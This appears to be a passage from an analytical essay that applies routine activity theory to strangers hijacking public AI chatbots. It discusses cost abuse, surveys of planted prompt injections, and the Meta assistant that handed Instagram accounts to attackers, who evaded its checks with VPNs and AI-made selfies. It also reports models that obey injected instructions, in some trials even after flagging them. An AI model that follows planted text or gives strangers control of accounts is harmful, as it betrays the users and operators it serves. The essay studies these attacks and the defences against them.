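Nobody has published Chipotle's bill, but a rough estimate is possible. Operators usually pay for each token that the model reads or writes. The software sends the whole conversation so far with each new message, so the input grows with every turn. Wild & Free Tools' *Customer Support Chatbot LLM Cost* (2026) gives figures for a typical support chat of five turns, with a reply of 250 tokens in each:

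- Input: 1,280 + 1,830 + 2,380 + 2,930 + 3,480 = 11,900 tokens
- Output: 5 × 250 = 1,250 tokens

Suppose the operator pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These prices are an assumption, and real ones differ widely between models. The chat then costs

11,900 × $3/1,000,000 + 1,250 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.036 + $0.019 ≈ $0.054,

or just over five cents.

Hardware prices provide a rough check on the first estimate. According to tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026), an H100, a chip widely used to run language models, rents for $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, and a long request can occupy part of one for several seconds. If each reply used a whole chip for five seconds, five replies would cost between one and five cents. This is close enough to the first estimate to suggest that it is not wildly wrong.

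A coding assistant uses far more tokens than a chat because it reads files, tries something, checks the result and tries again. Thoughtworks' *The token bleed* cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that such tasks take five to thirty times as many. At the assumed prices, one task costs the operator between $0.27 and $1.63. The table compares a thousand curious visitors with a hundred programmers who each run ten tasks a day through a shared tool.

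| Use of the bot | Cost of each | Number a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off-topic chat per visitor | $0.054 | 1,000 | $54 |
| Light coding tasks | $0.27 | 30,000 | about $8,200 |
| Heavy coding tasks | $1.63 | 30,000 | about $49,000 |

The numbers of visitors and programmers are invented, but the gap between the rows helps explain why commentators disagree about whether the problem matters. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), from the trade publication CIO.com, warns of higher bills and of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up its bill. A reply published a day later, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), argues that such requests may be rare and cheap enough to ignore, and that heavy restrictions could spoil a bot that wins new customers. Its example is a restaurant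 guest who pastes in the dietary needs of a party of twelve, which uses a lot of tokens but is the kind of request the bot is meant to handle.

Ignoring hijacking makes sense when strangers type their requests by hand, but much less once somebody has written software that sends them automatically, because the operator's costs can then rise a hundredfold with little effort from any one person. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, which is plausible for a tool that worked only briefly. An operator that pays its supplier a flat fee might not notice the use at all, and the supplier would bear the loss.

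### Inertia: how hard the bot is to redirect

An attacker who finds words that redirect a bot can publish them, and others can then copy them with almost no effort. A bot's inertia, or how hard it is to take over, can therefore be high for the first attacker but low for those who follow. Stealing televisions doesn't get easier in this way, because a burglar has to lift each one himself.

The web survey *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Soheil Khodayari and colleagues, gives an idea of how common copying is. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

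The researchers grouped the injections by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all injections. The most common, which told AI systems to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Almost all the injections (99%) told the model to drop its current task and do something else. Like Google's scan, this study searched for known phrases, which exaggerates the repetition. Even so, most of the people who planted this text apparently reused existing wording.

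These numbers cover text planted on web pages, so they don't measure how often strangers try to hijack bots that reply to them. Site operators placed 78.4% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20.1% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and only 1.4% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 differently worded ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of these, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read the page as plain text. For closed commercial models, such as OpenAI's, it was 0.6% across all formats.

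Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that an instruction is out of place. Most of the injections were invisible to human readers, for example in white letters on a white background or in technical information that browsers don't display. A model can see that someone hid the text only if it receives the page's underlying code. But the low rates for the longer formats are partly misleading, because they include trials that ended in an error, which doesn't show that the model resisted the injection. When the researchers supplied everything the server had sent, about a quarter of the trials ended this way, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six other trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

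Copied text therefore usually fails against recent models, at least when the task is to summarise a page. But a stranger talking to a bot can adjust the next attempt after a refusal. The bot in Alonso's demonstration refused his open request for programming help but complied once he presented it as part of a question about comics. So 8% probably underestimates what a persistent person can achieve. The results also suggest that an operator who chooses a small model to save money may get a bot that is easier to redirect.

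Many operators install a ready-made plugin instead of building their own bot, so every site that uses the plugin shares its weaknesses. *Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, identified thousands of websites with seriously vulnerable chatbot plugins. Of the 20 plugins studied, 8 lacked the same safeguard, and those 8 served more than 1,500 websites. An attacker who learns to redirect one of these bots may be able to use the same method on hundreds of others.

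### Visibility: how strangers find the bot

Every reply a bot posts in public can bring it to the attention of more people. A shop assistant is less conspicuous because only visitors to the shop's website see the chat window, and most of them came to buy something. Other attackers can quickly make such a bot better known without the company doing anything. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that he started his project because he had seen jokes about Pepper spread online. His project page then named Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia as further candidates and explained how to build similar tools for their bots.

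A bot is likely to attract more attackers as more people notice it. If, hypothetically, 1% of the people who notice a bot are willing to attack it, a shop's bot that 2,000 visitors notice in a week would attract 20 attackers. A post about the bot that reaches 200,000 people would attract 2,000. The real increase could be larger, since such posts tend to reach people who enjoy attacking bots and often include instructions.

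Some operators run bots that pass for people, but strangers have ways to find out. About a fifth of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection tried to detect AI visitors. Most of these asked any AI reading the text to include a particular word or phrase in its answer, a request that a human reader would ignore or never see. The researchers found them in forms, forums, support chats and account registration pages. In these cases the website's owner is usually testing a visitor, but the same trick works on a suspicious social network account. A bot that complies reveals that it is automated and that it takes instructions from strangers.

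### Access: who can write to the bot

A public bot usually answers at any hour, whereas physical targets are often accessible only at certain times. The bot is also usually free to use and accepts messages from any country, and a stranger whose first attempt fails can often start a new conversation. Some bots require an account on the platform, but on most social networks opening one takes a few minutes.

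Open access also lowers the legal risk for attackers. After the Chipotle project appeared, people online speculated that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The experts Gizmodo consulted thought this highly unlikely, because companies offer such bots to everyone for free. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, compared the practice to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Chipotle could perhaps have sued over its terms of use, though Lev-Aritz thought it would struggle to quantify its losses. She thought Dezendorf took a greater risk by inviting others to do the same, since this could help prove intent. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal".

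Most services can protect a sensitive function by making people log in first, but account-recovery assistants exist for people who can't log in. They have to respond to people whose identity hasn't been verified, some of whom will be lying about who they are.

### Four bots compared

The table gives ratings for typical bots of four kinds on each of the four components. The ratings are judgements about common designs, not measurements, and a particular bot may differ a lot from others of its kind.

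| Bot | Value | Inertia | Visibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reply bot, such as remoteli.io's | The operator's public voice, and little else | Very low in 2022, higher with recent models | High, because each reply is public | Anyone with a free account, at any hour |
| Shop assistant | Computing power, and replies worth a screenshot | Low to moderate, and often shared with other sites through a plugin | Moderate, until someone posts about it | Any visitor to the site, usually without an account |
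| Account-recovery assistant | Control of other people's accounts | High only if a separate system checks identity | Moderate, since people look for it when locked out | Has to include people who cannot log in |
| Bot with a wallet | Money that the attacker can take directly | High only if something other than the model limits payments | High if it posts in public, and higher still if anyone can look up its balance | Anyone whose messages reach it |

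An open reply bot is the easiest of the four to find and talk to, but an attacker gains little from hijacking it beyond amusement. The account-recovery assistant and the bot with a wallet offer much more, so people will spend longer trying to get past the model.

The operators of all four also face a conflict that householders don't. A family can draw the curtains and lock the door without making the television less useful, but a company that hides its shop assistant or makes customers register first loses some of the bot's benefit, because it wanted the bot to be visible and accessible. The company usually has more room to change the bot's value and inertia. For example, preventing a shop assistant from writing Python doesn't reduce shoe sales.

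### Do offender and target meet online?

In Cohen and Felson's theory, offender and target meet in a physical place at a particular time. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, asked whether the theory also applies on the internet. Distance hardly matters online, so one website is about as near as any other to a potential offender. Time is less orderly because people all over the world are online around the clock. If everyone is always close to everything, the theory is much less able to predict where and when crime will happen. Yar thought that its core concepts, including target suitability, could largely be applied to online crime, but he found enough differences between the two settings to make applying the whole theory unchanged problematic.

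In a 2011 study of cyberstalking among college students, Bradford Reyns, Billy Henson and Bonnie Fisher addressed the problem by arguing that offender and victim can meet through a network instead of in a physical place. The two need not be active at the same moment either, because a message can wait until its recipient reads it.

Their account fits public bots quite well. The attackers of remoteli.io reached it in one place, the replies on Twitter, within a single day. Planted instructions fit the idea of a delayed meeting, because they can stay on a page long before a bot reads them. Khodayari and colleagues checked old copies of the pages where they had found injections, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained one.

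But if any network connection counts as a meeting place and any delay is acceptable, almost every attacker has met almost every bot, and the meeting no longer explains why strangers attack some bots and leave others alone. The explanation then has to come from guardianship and from differences in value, inertia, visibility and access. Distance also still exists online in a weaker form, since a stranger is much more likely to come across a website his friends are posting about than another that is equally easy to reach.

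*Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) used a survey of 9,161 people in the Netherlands to test whether value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship predict who becomes a victim of six kinds of online crime. Visibility clearly made a difference. Accessibility had mixed effects, as did people's own caution and knowledge. Value had almost no effect, and the same was true of security software and other technical protection. The results partly answered a question Yar had raised earlier, by showing that some parts of the theory work better online than others.

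In 2016, Zarina Vakhitova, Danielle Reynald and Michael Townsley reviewed studies of online abuse and found inconsistent support for the theory. They thought this was partly because researchers had defined and measured its concepts poorly, so it is unclear whether the theory or the testing is at fault.

These studies concern people who suffered fraud, hacking or harassment. The finding on visibility is the easiest to apply to bots, because a stranger can't attack a bot he has never heard of. The finding on value applies less well, because surveys of individuals tend to measure value by something like income or savings, which a criminal who sends the same message to a million people can't see. Attackers can often see a bot's value in advance. For example, when an assistant offers to help users recover their accounts, a thief can tell that it could get him into someone else's account.

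## Why nobody stops the attack while it happens

A valuable, visible and easily reached target may still be safe if somebody is looking after it. Remoteli.io's bot kept answering its attackers until late in the day, although hundreds of people could see the attack and the operator could have switched the bot off at any time.

### Handlers, guardians and place managers

Routine activity theory originally had one kind of protector, the capable guardian. Later versions, developed mainly by Felson and the criminologist John Eck, have three. In the POP Center's *The Problem Analysis Triangle*, a handler controls the offender, a guardian protects the target and a manager controls the place. If a teenager is thinking of breaking a shop window, the handler might be his mother, the guardian a passer-by and the manager the owner of the shopping centre.

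Handlers depend on a personal tie to the offender, which is easy to escape online. People can hijack a bot alone and under an invented username, so a parent or employer may never hear of it. The people who do hear of it are often fellow enthusiasts, whose recognition is part of the reward. Rob Dezendorf built the Chipotle tool under his own name, even though this gave employers and clients some influence over him.

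The operator's staff are the obvious guardians, but watching every conversation is expensive. If a bot had 10,000 three-minute conversations a day, reading them all live would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts, and many operators install a bot to avoid paying for that kind of work. Other users could also act as guardians by reporting an attack when they see it, but on Twitter in 2022 hundreds of them joined in instead.

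The platform is the place manager for a bot on a social network. X can suspend an attacker's account, but it has little stake in one recruitment bot among millions of accounts. *Guardians on Guardianship* (Reynald, 2010) describes Felson's suggestion that people take the most responsibility for the places they belong to and for property closely connected with them. A shop that runs an assistant on its own website is both the operator and the place manager, so if the shop isn't paying attention, nobody else is likely to be.

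### Presence and capability

An operator might object that a guardian is always on duty, because the model reads every message and has instructions to refuse improper requests. But presence and capability are different things. Hollis, Felson and Welsh (2013), in *The capable guardian in routine activities theory*, reviewed three decades of research on guardianship and refined its definition. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite them for the principle that guardianship depends on capability, not presence. (Lemieux and Abouzeid, like Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, apply the theory to AI agents that break rules themselves, which is a different question from who protects a bot against strangers.)

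Reynald interviewed 255 residents of 13 neighbourhoods in and near The Hague in April 2008 to study what makes a guardian capable. All of them were at home or nearby during the day. She asked whether they had ever seen anything suspicious in their street and what they would do if they did. From their answers, she identified three requirements: willingness to supervise, ability to detect potential offenders and willingness to intervene.

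Thirty-eight residents, or 15%, couldn't describe anything suspicious because they paid no attention to the street. One said, "I don't supervise. That's not my responsibility." The interviews show that someone can be at home all day and be of little use as a guardian. Other residents watched closely, and one explained that recognising trouble took years of living there. The interviews can't establish how many crimes the watchful residents prevented, and people may overstate their readiness to step in.

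A model can easily supervise a conversation, since it reads everything a stranger sends. Detecting an attack is harder because many bots start each conversation afresh, with no record that 40 other strangers have made the same odd request that day. A model that does detect an attack may still fail to stop it. In a few of Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models obeyed an instruction they had just flagged as malicious.

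Presence alone also deters attackers less online than it does in a house. A burglar who sees a light in the window can't safely find out whether the person inside is alert, so he may go elsewhere. A stranger can safely test how alert a bot is by asking it for something, because a failed attempt usually brings only a polite refusal.

### Why a model is a poor guard of itself

Operators often write a protective rule into the bot's instructions, for example that it must not change an account without proof of ownership. A stranger's message then reaches the model in the same text as the rule. If the stranger claims to be the owner and to have already supplied proof, the model has to judge from that text whether the rule has been met, and then it acts on that judgement. If the message misleads the model, nothing else examines the request before the account changes hands, unless the operator has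 added a separate check.

Asking the model to check its own answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that the model accepts one false claim in ten. A check that fails at the same rate, but independently, would reduce the attacker's success rate to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a model rereading the same conversation tends to repeat its mistake. If it approves 80% of the false claims it has already accepted, the attacker still succeeds 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time. A second model does better only if the attacker's words don't sway it too, and Marco Buono's 2022 example included instructions for both models.

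Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that attackers can talk human support staff into giving them access to someone's account, and that AI bots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. Replacing the bot with a person would not remove the problem. A customer is better protected if the system requires the right code before it makes a change, even if an attacker has fooled the clerk or the bot. In the spring of 2026, such a check failed at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

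### The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and released it widely in March 2026. Meta (2026) said at launch that the assistant could answer questions, reset passwords and update profile settings, typically in under five seconds. Some of these actions were at first available only on Facebook, but Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. It promised that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but didn't list password resets among them.

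The attack needed very little skill. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that attackers asked Meta's AI assistant to link someone else's account to an email address they controlled. They then used the code sent to that address to set a new password and, in some cases, lock out the owner. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reports that no Meta employee or contractor took part in the chats.

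Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its systems recognised users' familiar devices and locations "better than ever". Attackers got around this with a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another town. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) adds that the system sometimes asked for a selfie, which attackers got past with AI. These checks were not capable guardians, because they relied on things a stranger could find out or imitate.

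In its March announcement, Meta reported that another of its AI systems had prevented an account takeover in early tests by noticing a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looks harmless alone. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's home town avoids the first of those signs. Meta hasn't said whether the system was monitoring the accounts that attackers stole.

### How the method spread and how many accounts it reached

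Hackers had reportedly known of the method since March. On 31 May, according to Krebs on Security, instructions began to spread on several Telegram channels, and pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the steps. Attackers put pro-Iranian images on the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and on the Obama White House's account, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attackers used this method.

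Others wanted money. Short usernames that Instagram's earliest users chose, such as common first names, sell as collectibles. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Thieves used to steal such names by deceiving the owner, taking over the owner's phone number or bribing phone company staff. Now they could ask the assistant instead, as could anyone who had watched the video.

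The official figures come from Meta's filings with state governments. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and says the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, lists 37 affected users in that state. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. If the rate were the same across the country, the American total would be just under 7,000, so the 20,225 probably include many users abroad.

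Meta described its count as an upper bound. It had counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and which an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of the people who entered may have been the real owners. Even afterwards, Meta couldn't always tell a locked-out user from a thief, and a guardian would have had to do so during the chat.

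*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report, gives fuller figures from internal documents. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two totals for breached accounts agree, so the 34,000 figure probably includes attempts that went no further than a password reset.

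The abuse lasted about six weeks by Meta's dates, and the company discovered it on the day the instructions spread publicly. Meta hasn't explained what alerted it, but the timing suggests that the publicity that brought in more attackers may also have alerted the company, which was able to stop them. Some victims couldn't recover their accounts through the assistant and found no way to reach a human.

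### Was the model to blame?

Meta told the state authorities that the assistant had "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code. That code should have compared the email address a person supplied with the one on the account and rejected a mismatch. Instead, the system sent the reset link to the address the person supplied. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, also told Isaac and Tan that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

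This explanation is convenient for a company selling similar bots to other businesses, but it fits what attackers did. They didn't need elaborate tricks to get the assistant to break a rule. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. It was still a hijacking, because strangers used ordinary messages to make the bot act against the people it was supposed to help.

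The case is therefore weaker evidence that models are gullible than many headlines suggested. If Meta's account is right, a model better at detecting fraud might have stopped some thieves, but a working email check would have stopped this method whether or not the model detected the fraud. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. That seems likely for an agent with a strict procedure, but thieves have bribed and fooled human staff too. Human staff would find it harder to match the speed and scale, since few support departments could have given away thousands of accounts in six weeks without anyone remarking on it.

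### Did two-factor authentication protect the victims?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, usually a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it worked. MacRumors reported that attackers seemed to have bypassed it in some cases. Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for taking apps apart to find unreleased features, claimed in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* to have lost a secondary account with two-factor authentication enabled.

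The better evidence suggests that this protection worked. The hackers who released the video said that their method failed against every account that had it, and they had no obvious reason to understate their success. Meta told the attorneys general that an attacker could log in only if the account's owner had not enabled it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carried a correction on 10 June, stating that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not compromised them.

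This distinction probably explains much of the confusion. The assistant could help an attacker change the password on a protected account, but the attacker would still have needed the second code to get in. An owner who saw the changed password might reasonably conclude that the protection had failed. Wong's case remains unexplained, and the attacker may have used another method. Meta's total can't show whether any protected accounts were taken over, because Meta defined it to exclude accounts with two-factor authentication.

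Two-factor authentication was a capable guardian against this attack because it required something the thief didn't have and couldn't get by talking to the assistant. But owners had to switch it on themselves, and thousands had not.

### Did the first fix hold?

Stone announced on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, more users reported stolen accounts, while members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked and advertised stolen names. Some Telegram users said Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that software could still reach the assistant behind it. Android Authority repeated this claim without confirming it.

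Meta gave a different account in its letter of 5 June. On 31 May it had disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from use and cancelled every reset link the tool had generated. It also promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool. Stone's "fixed" therefore meant that Meta had disabled the tool, since the email check was still unrepaired on 5 June.

The Tuesday reports don't prove that the attack still worked. TechCrunch warned that it was hard to know whether all the accounts had fallen to the same technique. Some owners may have noticed an earlier theft late, and Meta had begun sending its own password-reset emails after securing accounts on Monday, which could easily have alarmed people. Sellers on Telegram could also have been offering names they took before the shutdown. On balance, Meta's version is more credible, particularly because a false statement to dozens of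 state authorities would carry legal risks. However, no outside investigator has confirmed it, and Maine's listing gives no end date for the breach.

According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, "disabled" also meant only that Meta had decided to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, and to leave all other products on. Meta promised to review similar recovery processes. It had some reason to keep the programme, because it credited its automated support with a 30% increase in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts the previous year. That figure comes from Meta, which was promoting the service, but locked-out users do need help, and the old methods often failed them.

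### Taco Bell's drive-through

By August 2025, Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, had installed a bot that takes spoken orders at more than 500 drive-throughs, where employees were already present and could intervene. Customers posted videos of the bot's mistakes and of their own attempts to confuse it. In the best-known clip, a man orders 18,000 cups of water, and an employee takes over from the bot.

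This joke was easy to stop. The employee was already there to serve customers, so supervision cost the restaurant little extra. Anyone could see that the order was absurd without verifying the man's identity or knowing his history. Even if the software had accepted it, kitchen staff would have had to start filling cups, which left plenty of time to intervene. A password reset is harder to stop because it can be over in minutes, needs no employee to carry it out, and looks the same whether the owner or a thief requests it.

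Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that month that the company was reconsidering where to use the software. He thought people might do better than the software at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell kept the bot but planned to coach its teams on when to use it and when to monitor it or step in.

A single comic video is weak evidence of how often staff catch an attack. An employee would probably miss a subtler trick, such as getting the software to apply a discount the customer wasn't entitled to. The arrangement also suits a restaurant better than a website with 10,000 conversations a day. But supervision costs much less if a bot can pass on only unusual requests, or if the final step has to wait for a person.

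### The law as a distant guardian

Police and courts are seldom present when an offence happens, and they are even more remote when the attacker and the bot are in different countries. Their influence depends mainly on the attacker believing that they will act later. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits, among other things, obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access.

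In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read this prohibition narrowly. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use for his work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the computer and his reason for going in did not matter. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article for the Cornell Policy Review, that this leaves a gap for indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text on his own page and the AI agent reads it with permission, so nobody enters a part of a computer that is off limits to them.

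The same reasoning helps someone who hijacks a public bot directly. A shop that opens its assistant to every visitor has given them all access, and a visitor who talks it into writing a rude poem hasn't gone beyond that access. The lawyers Gizmodo consulted took a similar view of the Chipotle tool. The Instagram thieves are in a much weaker legal position, because they used the new passwords to enter other people's accounts. However a court judged their conversations with the assistant, the logins that followed look like ordinary unauthorised access.

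The law is less settled between these extremes, such as when a person persuades a company's bot to reveal another customer's records without logging in. Khanna cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who regards SQL injection as unauthorised access even though the attacker only types into a box open to everyone on a website. Kerr thinks the attack breaks shared norms about how people should get information from a server. A court could extend that argument to a bot, although a question in plain English is harder to distinguish from normal use than database code is.

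Another part of the act covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer. Khanna questions whether this wording covers natural language. "Information" seems broad enough to include a message, so the damage requirement may be harder to meet. The act defines damage as impairing data, a program or a system, and a bot manipulated into insulting its owner usually works as well as before.

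Even an operator with a plausible case has little reason to pursue a prankster. A company that sues under the act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which a handful of silly replies will not cause. It would first have to identify the person behind the username, and a lawsuit would draw more attention to the embarrassing screenshot. Prosecutors have more serious computer crimes to pursue.

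Harsher penalties would do little to change this. The hypothetical prankster in the attacker's rule expected a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, so it would take an expected penalty of 3 to stop him. If the chance of getting caught is one in 10,000, the penalty would have to be 30,000, which is 3,750 times the value of the attention he hopes to win. For a thief, both the chance of getting caught and the penalty are likely to be higher, but so is the reward.

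The law may have more influence over operators, because they have known addresses and money to lose. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, settled with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers from attacks such as SQL injection. Khanna proposes a similar duty for companies that deploy AI agents to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. Such a duty would make it more expensive for companies to leave conversations without a guardian, though it wouldn't provide one itself.

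Disclosure laws already apply some of this pressure. Stone refused to tell TechCrunch how many users the hackers had reached. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that Meta filed the number with Maine's attorney general within days, making it public.

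## Design changes that raise effort and risk

An operator whose staff can't follow every conversation has to build protection into the bot beforehand. In the attacker's rule, this protection can lower the chance of success (p) or raise the effort (C) or the expected penalty (qS). Researchers have measured the first effect far more often than the other two, mostly in tests of indirect prompt injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Few of these tests involve a stranger chatting with a shop's assistant, so their results are better for comparing defences than for predicting how often a particular bot will be hijacked.

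### Models trained to resist injection

Developers can train a model on examples in which a stranger's text conflicts with the operator's instructions, and reward it for following the operator. They increasingly use another model to write the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, partly because the usual robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models. An operator gets the benefit of such training by choosing a recent model. Honest customers rarely notice the training, though the model occasionally refuses a request needlessly.

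*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the emails, web pages and code that 13 models were reading. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. The $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents an attempt, which suggests that many participants were not motivated by money.

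Participants could read the conversation they were interfering with and knew which action to aim for, so they had an easier task than most thieves have. But they also had to hide their success, whereas a prankster wants people to notice.

Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, has since turned 1,804 attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives attack success rates against the model of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, the most resistant was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Contestants had originally written these attacks against other models.

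Attackers who adjust to their target succeed much more often. In another of Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker practised on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each task against the new model. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%.

Those two figures are largely due to another safeguard, under which Fable 5.1 may pass a request that looks like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the two coding tests came through Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 answered more than 3,000 requests itself without a failure. Fable 5.1 is not immune, though. The requests it answered were presumably those that looked least like hacking, and in a separate browser test, eight of 29 successful attacks did not involve a substitute model. An operator that switches to a cheaper model at busy times takes a similar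 risk, because an attack only has to work on whichever model answers.

Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score with no repeated attempts, while Google published no injection results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The direct-attack figure is more relevant to a bot that strangers talk to, but such scores depend heavily on which attacks the developer includes.

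### Input and output filters

A filter is separate software that inspects messages before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. An input filter might look for known attack phrases, while an output filter could stop a restaurant's assistant from sending computer code, whatever the customer said to get it.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of protection. The first screens the user's message, the second tells the model to give retrieved documents less authority than the operator's instructions, and the third checks the reply. In tests on 5,080 harmless and hostile samples with three older models, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer reduced it to about 39%. The filters typically added 61 milliseconds to a reply,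 a delay too short for customers to notice.

Customers would notice the false alarms, which affected 4.8% of harmless samples. Suppose a bot has 10,000 conversations a day and ten of them are attacks. At these rates, the filters would prevent about six successful attacks and interrupt about 480 honest customers, or 80 customers for each attack prevented. That might be worthwhile for an assistant that can reset passwords, but not for one that can only be made to say something rude. The ratio would be worse with a newer model, because fewer attacks would succeed without the filters.

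Filters are most likely to stop people who copy a known attack. In Anthropic's browser test, a filter on incoming text and a check on the model's actions together reduced successes from 2.64% of attempts to none. But the attacks came from earlier tests on another model, and nobody had adjusted them to get past these safeguards. Persistent attackers succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers broke through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

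### Narrow scope

Many operators try to limit what a bot will talk about. The simplest way is to give it an instruction, such as telling a shop's assistant to discuss only the shop's products. This relies on the model following the instruction, and a stranger can get it to ignore the instruction, as Alonso did at the comics shop.

A stricter design limits what the bot can send. For example, the model could read a customer's question and choose one of 200 answers that staff have written. A stranger might still get the wrong answer, but no message could make the bot write a poem insulting the company or debug a program. This stops pranksters and people looking for free computing, but it doesn't stop a thief if one of the permitted choices is to change the email address on an account.

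Prepared answers make the bot less flexible. The restaurant guest with a party of twelve and a long list of dietary needs would probably get a link to the allergen page. An operator can reduce this problem by letting the model write freely about a few subjects and using prepared answers for everything else, but the bot is then open to attack again on those few subjects.

No published experiment appears to have compared a narrow bot with a broad one on the same website. The agent tests offer some indirect support for narrowing a bot's scope. The benchmark attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model operated a screen and 0.0% of the time when it used defined tools. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a tightly constrained coding setting. The attacks also differed between settings, so these results can't show how much of the difference came from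 the narrower scope.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate, measured against an attacker who adapts, as a meaningful risk. By the earlier formula for retries, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at that rate is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

The result is the same whether one person tries 100 times or 100 people try once each. The second case may matter more for a bot on a social network, because once one person succeeds, the others can copy the attempt.

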